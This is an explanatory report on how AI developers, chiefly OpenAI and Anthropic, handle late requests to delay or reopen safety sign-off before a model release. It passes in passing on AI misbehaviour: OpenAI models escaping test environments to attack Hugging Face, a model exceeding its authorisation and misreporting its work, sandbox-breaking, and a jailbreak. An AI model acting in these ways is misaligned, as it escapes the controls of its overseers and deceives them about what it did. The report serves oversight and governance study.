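# Late requests to delay or reopen safety sign-off before an AI release

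## What is safety sign-off, and what makes a request late?

AI developers such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, test their most capable models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. For example, they test how much a model would help someone make a biological weapon or break into a well-protected computer system. No model has zero risk, so a person with authority has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. *Safety sign-off* is the recorded decision that the remaining risk is acceptable for a given release.

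A *late request* is a request to postpone or reopen a safety assessment when the developer has set a release date and that date is close, sometimes only days away. For example, a tester may want another week, an employee may have a result that contradicts the report, or a director or government agency may want to review the evidence again. "Late" refers only to timing and doesn't imply blame, since the person may have spoken up as soon as they could. A *dilatory request* is one whose purpose or only effect is delay, with no new evidence that could change the decision. A serious request and a dilatory one can look much the same when they arrive.

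### The weeks before a release

Other industries have long managed risk and have a settled vocabulary for it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists five stages that most standards share: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. Planning includes choosing the criteria for how much risk is acceptable. Sign-off belongs to the evaluation stage, when someone compares the measured risk with those criteria and either accepts it or asks for it to be reduced.

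In a typical AI release, the developer saves copies of the model during training, called snapshots or checkpoints. The version it intends to release is the *release candidate*. Testers run automated tests, then slower exercises, called red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model. Staff write up the results for a *review board*, the group inside or outside the company that examines the safety evidence and either makes a recommendation or decides. A named person or body makes the *go/no-go decision*, the final choice to release or not. The company then publishes a safety report, often called a system card.

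OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for the most severe risks, describes the reports used in safety sign-off. Each automated test has a preset threshold score that signals a possible dangerous capability. Staff compile the test scores in a Capabilities Report. A Safeguards Report covers how severe harm could occur, the protection against each route to harm, how well the protections work and how much risk remains. The review board, called the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards too weak and propose other conditions. The chief executive, or a person they designate, decides whether to release.

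Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new version of the framework was coming. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, says a model must pass one safety review to move from research to use by the company's own staff, and another before public release.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, commits it to documenting why the remaining risks are acceptable. The record has to include the foreseeable conditions under which that justification "may no longer hold". This clause is useful to anyone making a late request. For example, if the justification is that a filter blocks requests for exploit code, evidence that the filter fails bears directly on a stated condition. The *materiality test* is whether new evidence, if true, would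 probably have changed the decision, and it is far easier to apply when the decision-makers wrote down what they were relying on.

### Why findings arrive late

A problem found in the last week before a release can have a more ordinary explanation than carelessness in the weeks before.

The model keeps changing during testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (one model, released under two names with different safeguards) describes tests on several snapshots, with a final judgement based on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. For biological and chemical weapons, the experts generally worked with an earlier snapshot, without safeguards, that Anthropic considered representative. The automated tests for novel weapons ran on the final version. In its summary a couple of pages earlier, Anthropic says that all the evaluations ran on the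 final snapshot, which is hard to reconcile with this. The split makes sense because expert panels take longer than automated tests, but it means the released version gets less expert attention than the earlier snapshot did.

The version tested before a release can be stronger or weaker than the one released. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, examined an early version of Anthropic's next model. The blogger thezvi notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that this version was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. If it had been weaker, METR's results would have understated the risk.

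External evaluators, organisations outside the developer that test a model or check its safeguards, also tend to get access last. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the external evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues argue that in a short window, testers can catch obvious weaknesses with tools they already have, but usually cannot design new tests or rerun the ones that failed. With a window of 20 business days, however, the model may change so much that the public never gets the version they tested.

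One solution is to give outside groups access during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes November 2026 agreements that give METR and three other groups access to checkpoints, training data and OpenAI's researchers. How much this helps will depend on whether the groups also see the final version in time.

The 20 days also give a rough measure of what "close" means. With less than four weeks left, nobody can commission an outside evaluation of that length and still keep the release date.

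Sometimes new evidence turns a tentative finding into a firm one. On August 10, 2026, Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported OpenAI's preliminary view that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in Astra, its upcoming model. On September 1, after further tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet that threshold. Given suitable tools and access, it could find previously unknown security holes and develop attacks on a wide range of well-defended systems without a human directing every stage. Astra was the first OpenAI model to receive that designation. OpenAI's preliminary view was reasonable at the time.

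Testing has no natural end. OpenAI treats any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what users will eventually manage. That is surely right, but it means that another week of testing any model might always reveal something new. Because this is true of every release, it is not enough on its own to justify delaying a particular one.

### What people are asking for

"We need more time" can mean three quite different things.

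| What the person wants | Who typically asks | What happens to the assessment | What happens to the release date |
|---|---|---|---|
| To postpone an unfinished assessment and the release with it | Internal testers, external evaluators, the review board | It finishes later | It moves |
| To reopen a finished assessment | Employees, directors, external evaluators, governments | Some or all of it starts again | It moves if the board orders a hold |
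| To postpone the assessment but keep the release date | The developer's executives or product managers | It finishes after release | It stays |

When the assessment is unfinished, no sign-off exists yet. The tester is reporting that the result is unknown, and anyone who wants to release anyway has to justify doing so. The situation is different when a model has plainly failed, because the result is known. In September 2026 OpenAI decided against releasing a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, it fell short on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what work it had done.

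*Reopening* means reconsidering an assessment that the developer has already completed or signed off. People have made plans around that decision, so it is fair to expect the person asking to bring something new. OpenAI has committed to reviewing its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working as expected. It also has a fast track to its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) for urgent changes in its understanding of a model's safety. While a board considers a request to reopen, it can impose a *provisional hold*, a short stop with a fixed end date.

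The developer itself may also ask to release now and finish testing afterwards. This can sound modest because no test is cancelled, but it is a problem if the postponed test was supposed to inform the decision whether to release, since the result will arrive after that decision has been made. Testing after release is normal when it adds to earlier tests. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists it alongside tests during training and before deployment.

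Something similar seems to have happened at OpenAI, although there the tests went ahead and the schedule limited the safeguards around them. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026), published in The New York Times, reports that two employees emailed executives because they worried that the newest models lacked proper monitoring during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The workers, who spoke anonymously, said that no extra security measures followed. Months later, OpenAI models broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face, an AI start-up. We can only guess whether the monitoring would have prevented the attack, but the executives clearly let a release date decide a safety question.

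### Two ways to be wrong

A board that receives a late request can err by releasing a flawed model or by holding back a sound one.

Tests can also be wrong. Charnock and colleagues call it a false negative when evaluators miss a dangerous ability, and a false positive when they overestimate one. A bad test makes a bad decision more likely, but strong safeguards may still keep a release safe when the board relied on a false negative. A board with accurate test results can also decide badly if it puts too much faith in weak safeguards.

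Releasing a flawed model can, in rare cases, do extreme harm. OpenAI defines the "severe harm" its framework is meant to prevent as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its governance framework sets a lower threshold, which includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Most flaws will do far less harm, but a board has to care about the few that might do this much, and it usually cannot tell in advance which those are.

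Holding back a sound model also does harm, and people who worry about AI risk sometimes dismiss this too quickly. Mozilla uses Claude models to find security holes in its Firefox browser. One of its engineers said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the previous version's discovery figures (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Each week without that model leaves some of those holes open. Anthropic also found that its protein experts could do parts of drug design about ten times faster with Mythos 5.

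Holding a sound model for five days loses about five days of its benefits, whereas a flawed release can do its damage all at once. OpenAI reserves its closest tracking for harms that are immediate or can't be remedied. This difference is a good argument for short holds, but a weaker one for granting every request. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November, so a routine one-week hold would take up close to a tenth of each model's time as the newest version.

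Boards also have options between yes and no. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with safeguards that passed risky questions on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older, less capable model. Its head of product management told Axios (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026) that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" and that the safeguards would also catch some legitimate work. In effect, Anthropic accepted being slightly over-cautious with many users so that it could release the model at all. It could then loosen the safeguards as it learned more. In early testing, according to Help Net Security, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1.

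### Which releases a developer can take back

The harm from the first mistake depends heavily on whether the developer can undo it. Users send requests to a *hosted* model over the internet, while its weights, the numbers that training produces, stay on machines the developer controls, so the developer can switch it off. According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the US government forced Anthropic to do this with Fable 5 in June 2026, after learning of a jailbreak, a way of getting round the safeguards. The model had been out for three days.

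In an *open-weight* release, by contrast, the developer publishes the weights as a file, and people download it and run the model on their own computers. Deleting the original file doesn't remove those copies. OpenAI gave this as a reason when it delayed an open-weight model in July 2025.

Safety sign-off for a hosted release does not carry over to publishing the model's weights, because publishing them removes most of the developer's safeguards. OpenAI names three grounds for believing that malicious users will not cause severe harm with a model: the model resists their attempts to get dangerous help, monitors catch them, or only trustworthy people have access. Once anyone can download the weights, the developer can't monitor users or choose who they are, and users can retrain the model to stop refusing. For this reason, OpenAI counts publishing an existing model's weights as a change that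 can require a fresh assessment, and its testers are supposed to try retraining the model if the weights will be published.

A developer cannot fully recall even a hosted model. Attack code generated on the first day still works after the shutdown. Competitors may also have trained their own models on its answers, a practice called distillation, and those models remain available. Shutting the model down does stop further use, which helps a lot against misuse that builds up over months but very little against harm that takes one afternoon. A *staged release*, in which a limited group gets the model first and access widens later, reduces this risk because fewer people can do damage before a problem surfaces. It offers no such protection if the first group receives the weights and one member passes them on.

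## Who can delay a release under the developers' own rules?

The power to delay a release matters most before the go/no-go decision, because a developer can only partly take back a release. At OpenAI, many people can ask for a delay, but very few can impose one.

| Who | What OpenAI's rules let them do | Can they stop a release on their own? |
|---|---|---|
| Any employee | Report a possible breach of the safety rules; ask for a summary of the test results | No |
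| External evaluators | Test the model or give an opinion, if OpenAI invites them | No |
| The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) | Ask for more tests; advise against release | No |
| The chief executive, or a person they designate | Make the go/no-go decision | Yes |
| The board's Safety and Security Committee | Review decisions, demand reports, require safeguards, halt a release | Yes |
| The full board | Reverse a decision or order a different course | Yes |

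### From test results to a decision

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research itself. Every frontier model OpenAI plans to release goes through the framework's process. A small update usually doesn't, unless its abilities have jumped unexpectedly. If it's unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) makes the final decision.

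Whether OpenAI's framework covers an update is one of the few questions the company's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) decides outright, and the decision could matter a lot in the last week before release. Suppose an engineer notices, four days before a routine update, that the new version is far better than the old one at breaking into servers. If the SAG rules that the framework covers the update, OpenAI has to do an assessment it had planned to skip.

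For a model within the framework, the SAG starts with the Capabilities Report and can then conclude that the model has reached a danger threshold, conclude that it hasn't, or ask for a "deep dive". A deep dive is slower work, such as expert red-teaming, laboratory studies or tests by an outside organisation. OpenAI sets no maximum length for it.

OpenAI sets two thresholds, *High* and *Critical*. A model at the *High* level significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A model at the *Critical* level creates a new kind of threat and needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has specified what those safeguards must achieve.

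These thresholds give a tester more leverage than a right to ask for time would. OpenAI can refuse a request for another week, but if a tester shows that the model has reached the High level, that changes what OpenAI must do before it can release the model.

The SAG then reviews the Safeguards Report. It can ask for further evaluation, which makes this the natural stage for a tester's late request, and OpenAI doesn't limit how often it can ask. Each time, the SAG judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced this version of the framework, promised stronger requirements for what that phrase means in practice. An online review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't say how sure OpenAI has to be, and concludes that the framework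 "isn't much of a commitment".

The reviewer has a point. Without a stated level of certainty, two honest members of the SAG can disagree about whether the same jailbreak results make another week of testing necessary. The rules don't settle the disagreement, so a lot depends on who makes the final decision.

OpenAI also wants the SAG's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk of severe harm. This is mostly good advice for anyone writing a late request. For example, if a filter fails to block requests for exploit code, the SAG could recommend launching to vetted customers first instead of holding the model back from everyone.

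Almost any extra test is disruptive a week before a launch, even if it would have bothered nobody two months earlier. Someone who takes the wording literally could therefore treat a finding as less worth pursuing because it came late. The condition about severe harm should take precedence when the two conflict, but a board under pressure may need reminding of that.

The recommendation then goes to the chief executive or their designate, whom OpenAI calls "leadership" and who can reject it. Leadership also appoints the SAG's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs.

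OpenAI commits to recording the SAG's decision and reasoning, but not to recording a dissenting member's view or passing it on to the board. The chair and then the chief executive could therefore overrule a lone member who raises a late concern, without the board hearing about it.

Employees outside the SAG can report possible breaches of the framework, or problems with how OpenAI applies it, under a separate policy on raising concerns. OpenAI promises to track these reports and investigate them appropriately, but it sets no deadline and doesn't promise to hold the release in the meantime.

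Employees can also ask for a summary of the test results and of the SAG's recommendation, with some limits for highly sensitive information. The summary helps because an employee can't show that new evidence passes the materiality test without knowing what the decision was based on.

External evaluators have no comparable right. OpenAI brings them in when it thinks a release warrants it and good testing is available. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI promised in August 2026 to ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate Astra's hacking abilities before deployment, which is a weaker commitment than promising to wait for the results.

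### What the fast track speeds up

One provision lets the company ask the SAG to fast-track a report if a risk of severe harm develops rapidly. The SAG's chair should also coordinate with leadership on any immediate response.

A tester might discover on a Tuesday that a simple trick defeats the safeguards against biological weapons in a model due for release that Friday. The fast track could put the finding before the SAG on Wednesday. That same day, the chair could call the chief executive, who could postpone the release.

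The fast track speeds up the review but does not delay the release. OpenAI sets no time limit for the SAG's answer and no provisional hold on the release while the SAG works. If a release is planned for Friday and the SAG needs until Monday, the release can still go ahead unless the chief executive or the directors step in.

OpenAI also doesn't make clear who can start the process. It writes that "we can request a fast track", where "we" could mean any employee or only senior managers. An external evaluator would presumably have to persuade someone inside the company to make the request. The provision applies only to severe harm as OpenAI defines it, so a flaw that might kill twenty people would not qualify.

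### The no-filibuster clause

OpenAI's framework does not let its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) block a decision by prolonging discussion. Leadership "can also make decisions without the SAG's participation", and the SAG "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", as US senators do when they prolong debate on a bill so that it never comes to a vote.

This could mean only that leadership can go ahead when the SAG stalls, for example by asking for test after test without ever giving a recommendation. It could also mean that leadership doesn't have to consult the SAG at all. The word "filibuster" suggests the narrower reading, but the sentence about participation is broad and sets no conditions, such as a minimum wait, written reasons or notice to the board.

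Even on the broad reading, the clause removes only a procedural step, and OpenAI still may not release a High model without sufficient safeguards. But the SAG is responsible for judging whether safeguards are sufficient, so if leadership leaves it out, the people who want to release the model also decide whether it meets that standard.

There is a decent case for the clause. Without some limit, a member who opposes a release could always find one more experiment to run, and an advisory group could turn its right to ask for more evidence into a veto it was never given. Someone also has to be accountable for the decision, which is hard to arrange if a committee can block it by never finishing its work.

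The clause also allows a chief executive who learns of a dangerous flaw to stop the release without waiting for the SAG to meet.

The argument against the clause is that the SAG already has little power. Leadership can reject its advice, so the clause isn't needed to prevent a veto. The clause only removes the SAG's ability to make leadership wait to hear that advice. Leadership also picks the members and can replace them after a year, so a filibuster is unlikely.

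If the SAG recommends against a release and the chief executive overrules it, OpenAI has a written recommendation that employees can ask about and directors can read. That recommendation may not exist if the chief executive decides before the SAG has finished, so it is tempting to decide early when the advice is likely to be unwelcome.

On balance, OpenAI is right to want a limit on delay, but the clause is much wider than necessary. A deadline for the SAG's advice would deal with stalling just as well, and the chief executive would still have to hear the advice if it came in time.

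The no-filibuster clause may also have legal effects. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published its legal compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework, and called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. For more detail on who decides about deployment, OpenAI refers readers to the appendix containing the clause.

California can fine developers up to $1 million for violating their own safety frameworks, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) points out that it's unclear what counts as a violation. If OpenAI's leadership released a model without hearing from the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), the company could readily cite the clause in its defence.

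### The directors who can say no

The Safety and Security Committee is a group of OpenAI's directors. In September 2024, after the committee had reviewed the company's safety processes for 90 days, the board made it an independent oversight body. Its chair was Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were the head of the question-and-answer site Quora, a retired US Army general and a former general counsel of Sony.

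According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), executives brief the company's Safety and Security Committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. The committee, together with the full board, can delay a release "until safety concerns are addressed". Such a delay has no fixed end date, so it is stronger than a provisional hold.

The Preparedness Framework describes the committee's powers in milder terms. The committee can see how the process works, review decisions and demand reports, and the full board can reverse a decision "where necessary". A reversal is most effective before launch, especially if OpenAI plans to publish the model's weights.

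The committee's power became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public mission) controlled by the original nonprofit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, could have objected but agreed not to in return for a list of commitments.

The most important commitment for late requests is in the memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025), which confirms that the committee can halt a release even where "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". The commitments in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) include the same power.

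The committee can stop a release over risks that the Preparedness Framework leaves out. The framework covers only a few kinds of harm, and only on a very large scale. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from it and moved that risk to other policies. Suppose a tester finds, three days before a release, that the model is very good at persuading teenagers not to seek medical help. Even solid evidence of this wouldn't meet any threshold in the framework, but the committee could still stop the release.

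The terms also require the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions. A director can therefore vote against a delay because it would keep a useful model from patients or scientists, but not because it would hurt the quarter's revenue. It will be hard to tell which reason motivated a vote. The rule applies to directors, but the chief executive makes the ordinary go/no-go decision.

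As the committee's chair, Kolter sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's. He can attend all of the company's board and committee meetings and receives the same information as its directors. OpenAI can rewrite the Preparedness Framework at any time, but it must notify California's attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority, such as removing its power to delay a release.

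Even some of OpenAI's critics welcomed the terms. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called the result "inherently contrary" to the charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the original plan, and singled out the power to halt a model's release. The committee had been able to delay releases since 2024, so the attorneys general mainly made that power explicit and harder to remove.

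Under the California memorandum, the committee is to have "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, but the phrase is ambiguous. If it means that a release needs the committee's approval, a late request that reaches the committee on Thursday blocks a Friday release until the members decide. If it means that the committee can object when it chooses, the release goes ahead on Friday unless the members act in time. A separate contract between the nonprofit and the company is supposed to set out the right. OpenAI has to give that contract to the attorney general, but the memorandum doesn't require OpenAI to publish it.

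The other weak point is how the committee learns of problems. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee would regularly meet representatives of the safety and security teams, which helps, but most of its information comes through executives. Neither the framework nor the two states' terms gives a tester or an external evaluator the right to take a late finding straight to Kolter. If the finding never leaves the testing team, he can't use his power to stop the release because of it.

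### The rewrite OpenAI announced in August 2026

OpenAI announced a rewrite of its Preparedness Framework on August 18 in response to the Hugging Face breach and the early results on Astra. Constantin reported that OpenAI considers the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer suited to the systems the company is building.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version as of early December. It still used the existing framework when it gave Astra its Critical rating on September 1. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* also described OpenAI's testing in terms of that framework in mid-November. As far as outsiders can tell, the no-filibuster clause still applies.

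In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but Astra seems to have reached that level before any update. OpenAI described safeguards for Critical models when it announced Astra's rating, so it may have met its own requirement to specify them. However, that announcement was about one model, and OpenAI left the framework itself unchanged.

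The changes OpenAI made in August mostly concern work inside the company. OpenAI now requires close monitoring of its most capable models during reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour and adds about 20% to the computing cost.

OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, and kept work on Astra paused until it met the new security standard. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said teams would have to wait "as long as it takes to get there" (Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*).

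Management imposed this delay on its own researchers and tied it to a condition instead of a date. The SAG can recommend the same kind of delay for a release, but can't order one.

More guidance followed at the end of September. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that this guidance applied to reinforcement learning and explicitly not to deployment. OpenAI said it was still working towards safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. It was also working on "a framework to codify these practices", but it is unclear whether this is the promised rewrite.

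By November, OpenAI counted safety cases among the processes it had introduced, alongside the separate reviews before staff use and before public release.

The earlier review should make late requests less common because it requires a formal decision while no customer is waiting, when moving the date is less disruptive. Staff who then use the model every day may also notice faults that no test was designed to find. OpenAI doesn't explain what happens if they find one after the model has passed its review for public release.

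OpenAI writes in its November description that its decisions at each stage "may be reviewed" with the SAG, but the April 2025 framework makes the SAG responsible for reviewing every release within its scope. The wording may just be loose, or it may reflect that the new process covers more than releases. If OpenAI means that SAG review is optional for public releases, leaving out the SAG would no longer be an exception, and the no-filibuster clause would hardly be needed. The new framework should settle which meaning is intended.

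### How other developers' rules compare

Anthropic's counterpart to the Preparedness Framework is its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The May 2025 version provided for a Responsible Scaling Officer to help carry out the policy. Staff could report possible breaches to that officer anonymously.

Anonymity helps when a junior tester disagrees with a manager who is keen to launch. It works less well when the release is three days away, because the officer may have no quick way to ask the tester how they got the result.

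Anthropic's earlier policies also gave a worried employee a clear rule to cite. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that policy with a substantially different one.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. OpenAI reserves a narrower right to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

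Under Anthropic's old policy, someone making a late request might have needed only to show that a required protection was missing. That may not be enough under the new policy, because a release can fall short of the industry-wide standard and still be consistent with the company's own plans.

In exchange, Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports, which explain whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks, and it aims to have credible outsiders review them. It describes its governance commitments as similar to those in the previous policy, so it has probably kept the officer and the anonymous channel. Like OpenAI, Anthropic also reviews a new model before staff start using it, and its *Risk Report* (2026) covers that review.

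The evidence on Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI is less direct. Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the published frameworks of twelve developers, including these five, against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%.

METR lists accountability and conditions for halting development among the common elements of developers' safety policies. Research has found, however, that most developers leave it unclear who has the final decision or a veto. Many also use phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development, and an employee can't hold a company to something it only said it might consider.

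Stelling and colleagues also looked for an executive whose job is to manage risk. Anthropic scored 75% on this criterion. Microsoft scored 25% because it mentions a related role without describing it in detail. The median score was zero, and Stelling and colleagues don't credit OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon or xAI with having one. Seven of the twelve developers scored zero on involving internal auditors, who could check afterwards whether a company had handled a warning properly.

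These scores call for some caution. SaferAI helped design the standard it applied, and the study measures what companies write down, which may differ from what they do. A company with vague rules may still listen carefully to a tester who calls the night before a launch. The scores also date from 2025, and Anthropic alone has issued five versions of its policy in 2026.

Neither of OpenAI's two frameworks has a rule for a request that arrives in the last days before a release. They don't set a deadline for an answer or establish whether the person asking for time or the person refusing it has to make the case. The no-filibuster clause comes closest, but it only limits delay. The main findings of Stelling and colleagues don't cover late requests. A developer that hasn't made clear who decides on a release probably hasn't worked out who may ask for another week.

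Governance is also where developers could improve most easily by copying each other. If one company adopted the best practice that Stelling and colleagues found on each governance criterion, it would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%. Developers don't need new research to name the person who can stop a release, though they do need it to close some of the other gaps in these frameworks, such as how to measure the risk of losing control of a model.

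## How does release pressure affect the review?

Pressure to meet a release date can weaken a safety review without anyone overruling the reviewers. Testers run fewer tests, and the review board has less time to think about the results. This usually looks like ordinary scheduling and may not break any written rule.

Release pressure also causes late requests. If a tester first receives the release candidate eight days before launch, any request for more time with it has to come in those last eight days.

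### How much time testers get

The best-known evidence on testing time is a Financial Times report of April 11, 2025, which drew on eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on Investing.com, says that staff and outside groups had recently had only days to evaluate models, and that the tests had become less thorough. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that testers had six months with GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, but only days with o3, its new model in 2025. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers sometimes had less than a week, and that one current tester thought OpenAI should be getting more cautious instead of less.

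The sources were anonymous, and the comparison is between a very long test and a very short one. METR had three weeks with o3, so not every tester was limited to days. Short tests also predate o3, since OpenAI squeezed the testing of GPT-4o into about a week in 2024.

According to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*, testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities only after two months of testing. With only one week of testing, OpenAI would have released the model before anyone knew about them.

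That comparison makes the later tests look a little worse than they were. GPT-4's testers were probably inventing many of their methods as they went, and a test that took weeks to design may take an afternoon to rerun. Extra time is most useful for finding abilities that nobody has thought to test for.

OpenAI published its current Preparedness Framework four days after the Financial Times report. In the introduction, OpenAI defends faster testing, though it didn't present the document as a reply. It says advances in reasoning let it improve models with less new training, so it releases them more often. It therefore wants automated tests that can keep up with that pace, with occasional deep dives to check that those tests still measure the right thing. It also expects most releases to reuse safeguards it has already tested.

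This system is sensible when the new model resembles the last one, but much less reassuring when the model can do something its predecessors couldn't, because the old tests and safeguards may not cover the new ability.

By 2026, it was hard to imagine a developer testing a finished model for six months. Fable 5.2 came only about two months after Fable 5.1, so Anthropic probably had nowhere near six months to test it. Letting experts work on an earlier snapshot, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.1, gives them some more time.

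OpenAI took about three weeks to move from a preliminary view of Astra's hacking ability to a firm finding, which gives a rough idea of how long it takes to answer a hard question. That work covered a single type of risk, and OpenAI had far better access than any outsider gets.

Time pressure affects external evaluators most, as Charnock and colleagues found with two Claude models. OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire partly address this. ITPro reports that Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. This work can continue for months because it doesn't have to fit between a release candidate and its launch.

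### Reviewers who work for the people waiting to launch

A release date can influence a reviewer even if nobody threatens them. A tester who asks for another week knows which colleagues will have to rearrange their plans. The people a flaw might hurt are strangers, and the flaw may turn out to hurt no one.

OpenAI's leadership picks the members of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which makes the effect of release pressure worse. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that somebody should challenge each important decision before the company acts on it, and that this person's pay and promotion should not depend on the decision going through. An advisory group whose members owe their seats to the chief executive would struggle to meet that standard.

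Large financial commitments also add to the pressure to release on time. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Many of these agreements run for years, and Anthropic has to pay for them from revenue or funds it raises. A one-week delay is trivial on that scale, though a reputation for missing release dates might matter.

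One of two public accusations against OpenAI about this kind of pressure is a lawsuit that California filed in November 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged that OpenAI's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The number would matter if California can prove it, because bad luck could explain a single breach but not 80 incidents.

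ITPro's article includes no direct answer from OpenAI to the claim about its culture. After the suit, the company announced its agreements with the four evaluators and said that public reports from independent assessors would give people a clearer view of how developers manage risk. It linked the agreements to its earlier commitment to the White House.

The other accusation came from David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports. He had resigned by early October 2026 and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed.

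Robinson was well placed to see how results became reports, but a general judgment of a company's culture doesn't show what happened in any particular review. OpenAI can also point to delays, such as the pause on Astra and the decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. In both cases, however, the company already had a worrying result. A tester with an unfinished result has a weaker case for delay, and neither example shows that OpenAI would move a release date to let the tester finish.

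### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing report

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and called it its most capable model yet, but published no safety report with it. The report was still missing on April 9, according to *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025). Google had promised at the White House in July 2023 to publish such reports, including the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, for major new models. It had since made similar promises at international meetings.

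A spokesperson for Google DeepMind, which builds Gemini, replied that the company had tested the model before releasing it and that a report was "forthcoming". Google didn't answer when Nolan and Kahn asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model too.

If Google's account is right, it postponed the report but not the tests, which is a much smaller failing than releasing an untested model. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute compared the industry's attitude to putting a car on the market and looking into its safety later. That comparison would be unfair to Google if it had completed the tests, but outsiders had no way to check.

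The delay also kept outsiders out of the decision. An academic who found a dangerous behaviour in the first week couldn't tell whether Google had already considered it and judged it acceptable. Without a report, nobody outside the company could apply the materiality test, because they couldn't check whether new evidence contradicted Google's reasoning.

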